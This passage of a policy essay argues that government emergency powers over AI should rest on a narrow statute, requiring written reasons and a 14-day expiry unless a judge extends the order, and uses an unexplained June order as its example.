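The June withdrawal supports this concern. According to AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, the government still hadn't officially explained weeks later what prompted the order or why it lifted the restrictions. But officials acted without a dedicated law, so rejecting every new emergency power would leave them free to improvise again. A narrow statute could allow them to act only on a few severe harms and require them to give written reasons, with any dangerous details kept confidential.

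An AI law could copy the procedure that lets the health secretary suspend a drug before a hearing, because it allows the government to act quickly but makes a senior official take responsibility. The law could also make such orders expire after, for example, 14 days unless a judge extends them. With that limit, the government would have had to justify the order of 12 June to a judge by 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls.
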